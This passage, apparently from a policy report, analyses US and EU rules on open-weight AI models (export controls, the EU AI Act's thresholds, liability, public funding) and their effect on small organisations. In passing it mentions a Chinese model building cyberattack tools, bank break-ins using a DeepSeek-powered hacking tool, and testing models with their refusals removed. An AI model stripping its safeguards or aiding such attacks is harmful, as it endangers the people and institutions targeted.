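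Section 1651 names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai), Moonshot and Alibaba. It also covers "derivative models", which are made from a restricted model by further training, distillation (training a model on another model's output), quantisation or merging. NVIDIA's 4-bit copy of GLM-5.2 would presumably count, although an American company made it. A model with an American name might also count if its developer trained it partly on text generated by Qwen, and a small supplier would have no way to find out for itself whether that had happened.

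The House and Senate must still agree on one text of the defence bill. The full House had passed its own version by mid-October, according to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026). A separate, milder bill would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

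The House committees on homeland security and on China want to go further than the FIREWALL Act. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that their twelve recommendations include barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Such bans could affect a non-profit that runs a job-training programme under a federal contract, or a small rural water company, even if neither sells software.

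The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compares Chinese models to Huawei's telecoms equipment. A House committee warned about Huawei in 2012, but carriers, most of them small and rural, kept buying its equipment because it was cheap and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to replace it. The comparison is a fair warning to small organisations, which tend to buy on the same basis. But an office that uses a Chinese model through a standard interface can switch to another model in an afternoon. Switching is much harder for an organisation that has trained a model further on its own records, since it would have to repeat the training and the tests.

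Under the plan that officials discussed in November, companies would have to disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. This would probably do Airbnb little lasting harm, but a charity that depends on one nervous funder might drop the model if the rule ever applied to organisations of its size.

### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, developers who supply a new model in the EU have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to businesses that build on the model, have a policy for obeying copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data. Developers are exempt from the first two requirements if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, with information on its architecture and use. They must still have the copyright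 policy and publish the training summary.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model with published weights does not count as open source if its licence allows only research or makes large users get a separate licence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence should qualify. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so those may not qualify. A small firm building on a model that doesn't qualify could benefit, because the developer would then owe it documentation.

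The exemption also ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this once training has used more than 10^25 calculations, and the Commission can also designate a model below that level. The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A common approximation shows which models are likely to cross the line:

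training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5.2 does, reaches 10^25 operations after about 42 trillion tokens of training. A 27-billion-parameter model that uses all its parameters for each token reaches that level after about 62 trillion. The largest open-weight models may therefore lose the exemption, while most models that fit on one GPU probably keep it.

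An organisation that trains a model further can count as a developer under the law, but only after a very large amount of training. The guidelines set the usual threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. Suppose a charity takes a model that was trained on 15 trillion tokens and trains it on 10 million tokens of its own letters. It would need about 5 trillion tokens, or 500,000 times as many, to reach the threshold. Even then, its duties would cover only the changes it had made. Quantising a model uses far less computing, so it shouldn't reach the threshold.

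Some developers' licences exclude the EU, which makes it easier for other companies to take on a developer's duties by accident. If a company builds such a model into a product and supplies it in the EU, the guidelines treat that company as the model's provider. This could happen to a small software firm that has never trained a model, so such a firm should check the licence for the words "European Union" before it starts.

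The Act's separate rules on high-risk uses still apply when a model has an open-source licence. A clinic that uses a model to rank job applicants has to consider those rules whether the model is Qwen or Claude.

Attempts to amend the Act have focused on these high-risk rules. The "digital omnibus", which the Commission proposed in November 2025 and the EU's institutions negotiated in 2026, was mainly meant to delay them and simplify compliance. The Commission did not propose ending the open-source exemption or changing the 10^25 threshold. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

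That power matters to small users because the Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer outside Europe might exclude the EU rather than go through the process. Copies already on European servers would keep working, but a European charity's usual host might not be able to offer the next version.

### Why export controls work poorly on published weights

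Cremean (2026) defines export controls as federal rules that restrict the movement of goods, technology and information across borders. They work by making exporters check who is receiving something. Unlike a company shipping a machine to a known address, someone who posts a file for anyone to download does not know who will take it.

Just Security, a law and policy journal, points out that developers could comply with such a control only by checking every user's identity, which would end open access. A control on foreign users would also do nothing about misuse at home. A small organisation would find an identity check a nuisance when it first downloaded the model, and a serious problem if the developer approved only large, well-known customers.

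Controls are even less useful against weights published abroad. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which limits what Americans may supply to listed companies, but anyone can download its models. The listing has not cut Americans off from Zhipu's technology, although some accounts of the July discussions suggested that an Entity List entry would do so. In September 2026, according to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer found that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

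Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, concludes that controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest opportunity to apply them is before publication, while the weights are still on the developer's servers. The order that led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June shows how quickly a government can act against a model that only one company can run.

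Governments can also restrict the chips that developers need. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, says that Chinese developers smuggle US-designed chips and use overseas data centres to get around the controls. The Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access in November. These restrictions don't affect weights that are already public, but they may slow the next release.

American companies can also slow China's progress on open models. Many officials believe that Chinese developers copy US models by distillation. Zhou reports that Anthropic introduced new defences in October, including limits on editing past conversations, and said they had cut the reasoning text that others could extract by 90 to 99 per cent. If the House committees are right that much of China's progress rests on distillation, small organisations that run Chinese models to escape large providers still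 depend on those providers indirectly, and better defences at Anthropic would make free models weaker. But the committees had strong reasons to stress this explanation, and it can't easily account for open models that beat closed ones on some tests.

### How a small organisation could lose its fallback

MacCarthy wants a ban on models that fail a safety test and argues that it could be enforced. Most people get weights from a site such as Hugging Face or use them on servers owned by companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and US law can regulate all of these. He thinks a ban would not stop every criminal but would push dangerous models underground, as the law does with stolen credit cards.

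Rules on download sites and commercial hosts are a reasonable answer to casual misuse. They work better for large models than small ones, because few people own the hardware for a 1.4 TB file, while people can copy a 15 GB file between laptops. But charities also get their models from these sites and hosts, and a charity is much more likely than a criminal to obey the law. The rules would therefore affect law-abiding users first, which is acceptable only if the model is truly dangerous.

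A rule can also have this effect without banning anything. War on the Rocks, a national security publication, argues that Congress should extend software liability to the distribution of AI models, but leaves open how much responsibility a platform such as Hugging Face should bear. As an invented example, suppose liability costs a host $100,000 a year in audits and insurance for each model it offers, and the host keeps a fifth of what customers pay. The ten-person office spends about $17 a month on GLM-5.2, so the host would keep about $41 a year from it and would need about 2,450 such offices to cover the liability cost of that model.

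A popular model would easily attract that many customers, but a fully open model with few users, or one for a small language, would not. Even without this cost, mySociety could not find a host that sold OLMo-2 by the token. Liability would therefore tend to leave a few big models sold by a few big hosts, the kind of concentration that open weights are supposed to reduce.

An office with a reserve account might not notice for months that the model was gone. The host would announce the retirement by email, but nobody would read it because nobody used the account. The office would find out on the day its main provider failed. An organisation with its own copy of the weights is better protected, but it may still need the download site when a disk fails or a new version fixes a security problem.

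A fallback is most useful when a different authority controls it, because one government could limit both the main service and the fallback. In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use the newest closed models, although an official said the White House does not approve releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). If the same administration also discouraged hosts from offering Chinese models, an American charity could find both of its options weakened in the same month.

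### Who is lobbying, and why

NVIDIA gains from almost any model that runs on its chips. It has invested about $800 million in Reflection, the American developer that released the open-weight model Beam in October, and Zhou expects accessible models to increase demand for NVIDIA's hardware. MacCarthy credits NVIDIA and the new Little Tech Association with leading the campaign that kept open models out of the testing framework. Meta wants to publish its own models, and companies that build products on other people's models want those models to be cheap.

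On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic lose customers to free alternatives. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accuses the leading closed labs of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". Axios's sources also said that major AI companies or their allies had suggested restrictions every few months. Dario Amodei denies that Anthropic wants a ban. His point that nobody can recall published weights is true regardless of his commercial interests.

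Dean Ball drafted the AI Action Plan, which supports open models, and now works for OpenAI. According to CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, he favours official guidance that would make using Chinese open-weight models a greater regulatory risk. CEPA says most of the American AI industry disagrees with him and Amodei.

The Chinese government has interests too. The House Homeland Security Committee quotes state researchers who describe cheap exports as a way to create lasting dependence, and says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. The committee's members benefit politically from being tough on China, but the two claims are consistent enough to concern any organisation that plans to rely on future releases from Chinese labs.

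Charities and clinics have had little visible part in the debate over rules on open weights. NVIDIA happens to share their interest in keeping weights available, but not their interest in cheaper graphics cards.

### Five options compared

| Option | Effect on a small user | Effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Keeps every model that developers choose to publish | Depends on what developers do voluntarily |
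| Testing before release | Waits a few weeks, and may lose models from poorly funded developers | Catches some dangerous models before they are public |
| Capability threshold | Little change at first for models on its own hardware, but may lose the strongest hosted ones | Could be large if the main countries apply it, small if only one does |
| Limits by country of origin | Loses most of the best models of every size | Very little, since criminals can still download them |
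| Public funding | Gains models and cheaper computing while the money lasts | Depends on the conditions attached |

**No restriction** is closest to the current US position and suits a small organisation best in the short run. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) defends a mix of open and closed models partly because it lets defensive tools spread widely. But allowing every release doesn't guarantee that companies will keep publishing open models. Meta has slowed its releases, and Beijing may intervene.

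Misuse is also no longer hypothetical. The House Homeland Security Committee describes break-ins at several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October, where the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker might have succeeded with a different model, but the break-ins make it harder to argue that governments should wait for the first serious case.

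**Testing before release** would affect small users little. The June executive order lets the government get access to certain models in the 30 days before release. If Moonshot had waited 30 days for such a test, Kimi K3.1 Pro would have been 94 days behind the closed models at release instead of 64. That delay would make little difference to an office that keeps the same model for a year.

The cost would matter more to developers, particularly non-profits and university groups. Exempting models well below the frontier would solve most of that problem. The tests would also need to cover a version of the model with its refusals removed, as OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss did.

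Governments could also test models after release. CNAS (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment of each advanced Chinese system within 72 hours of its release. These assessments would give a clinic choosing a model better evidence than the developer's own claims without delaying releases, though they could not prevent misuse.

A capability threshold is the most direct answer to the danger of irreversible releases. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) look for a middle course between fully open and fully closed release. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, they place their hopes in better safeguards, new standards and a society better prepared for misuse.

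How the threshold is set matters a great deal to small users. The EU bases its threshold on the computing used in training, which is easy to measure but a rough guide to danger. A developer can distil a large model into a small one with a fraction of the computing, so a fairly dangerous small model could fall below the threshold. A threshold based on tests of dangerous skills would cover that model and exempt a large model that is good at translation but bad at hacking. Such a threshold costs more to apply, and people will argue over the tests.

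**Limits by country of origin** would be the worst option for most small organisations. Every model in the earlier comparison of what fits on a cluster, a server, a GPU and a laptop comes from a Chinese developer. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, found that Alibaba's Qwen family had the largest model ecosystem on Hugging Face. An American office that had to give up Qwen could use gpt-oss on one large GPU. One with a server could use Ergo, or Beam, whose 501 billion parameters would take about 250 GB at 4 bits each. These replacements are usable, but the office would have far fewer models to choose from.

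Criminals would lose almost nothing under a limit based on a model's origin, because the weights would stay online outside the United States. But the limit would reduce the risk that a foreign developer has built hidden faults or political bias into a model that American institutions depend on. That may justify the limit for a defence contractor, but it is a weak reason to restrict a food bank that translates leaflets. Testing the model would reduce the food bank's risk more than the limit would.

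Limits on releasing American weights could backfire as well. Just Security argues that most universities, start-ups and public-interest bodies will build on open models whatever the US government does, because they can't afford to train their own or depend entirely on expensive closed ones. If American developers stopped publishing weights, these users would move to Chinese models.

Public funding is the only option that adds to what small organisations can use. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, written for RAND, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) recommend more support for American open models, with incentives for permissive licences. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the chairmen of the two House committees want American open-weight developers to have access to federal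 computing. They also examined whether current policy leaves users to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026). But the White House's August technology strategy does not mention open weights in its 24 pages, according to Stan (2026) in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*.

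Nathan Lambert expects companies to pay for open models together. In *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he argues that near-frontier models will soon cost billions of dollars to train, so fewer and fewer companies will give them away. NVIDIA is paying for open models now, but might stop if those models compete with its biggest customers or if its chip profits fall. Companies that depend on open weights would then have a reason to share the cost. Lambert thinks many would pay a tenth of the price of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium works well.

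A one-fiftieth share of the cost of a $5 billion model is $100 million. No charity will join at that price, so small organisations would depend on the members' choice of licence. They would also have no say over the size of the models, since Lambert lists that say as one of the benefits of paying. A bank with its own data centre might vote for a model with a trillion parameters when a clinic needs one with 30 billion. Lambert says his instinct is to predict that the consortium would fail, because training a good model takes a single focus and a consortium has to please everyone.

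Public money could buy a seat in the consortium for users who can't pay, on condition that the consortium publishes a version that runs on one GPU, allows anyone to use it and tests it before release. But even with free weights, a small organisation has to pay for a machine and someone to look after it. The American proposals mostly offer computing to developers, whereas the German university services offer it to users. Kunkel's estimate of €28.8 million to serve 3.6 million people for six years is less than a third of one member's share in Lambert's consortium. Even if the true cost were several times higher, a government could help small organisations more in the short term by running existing models for them than by training another one.
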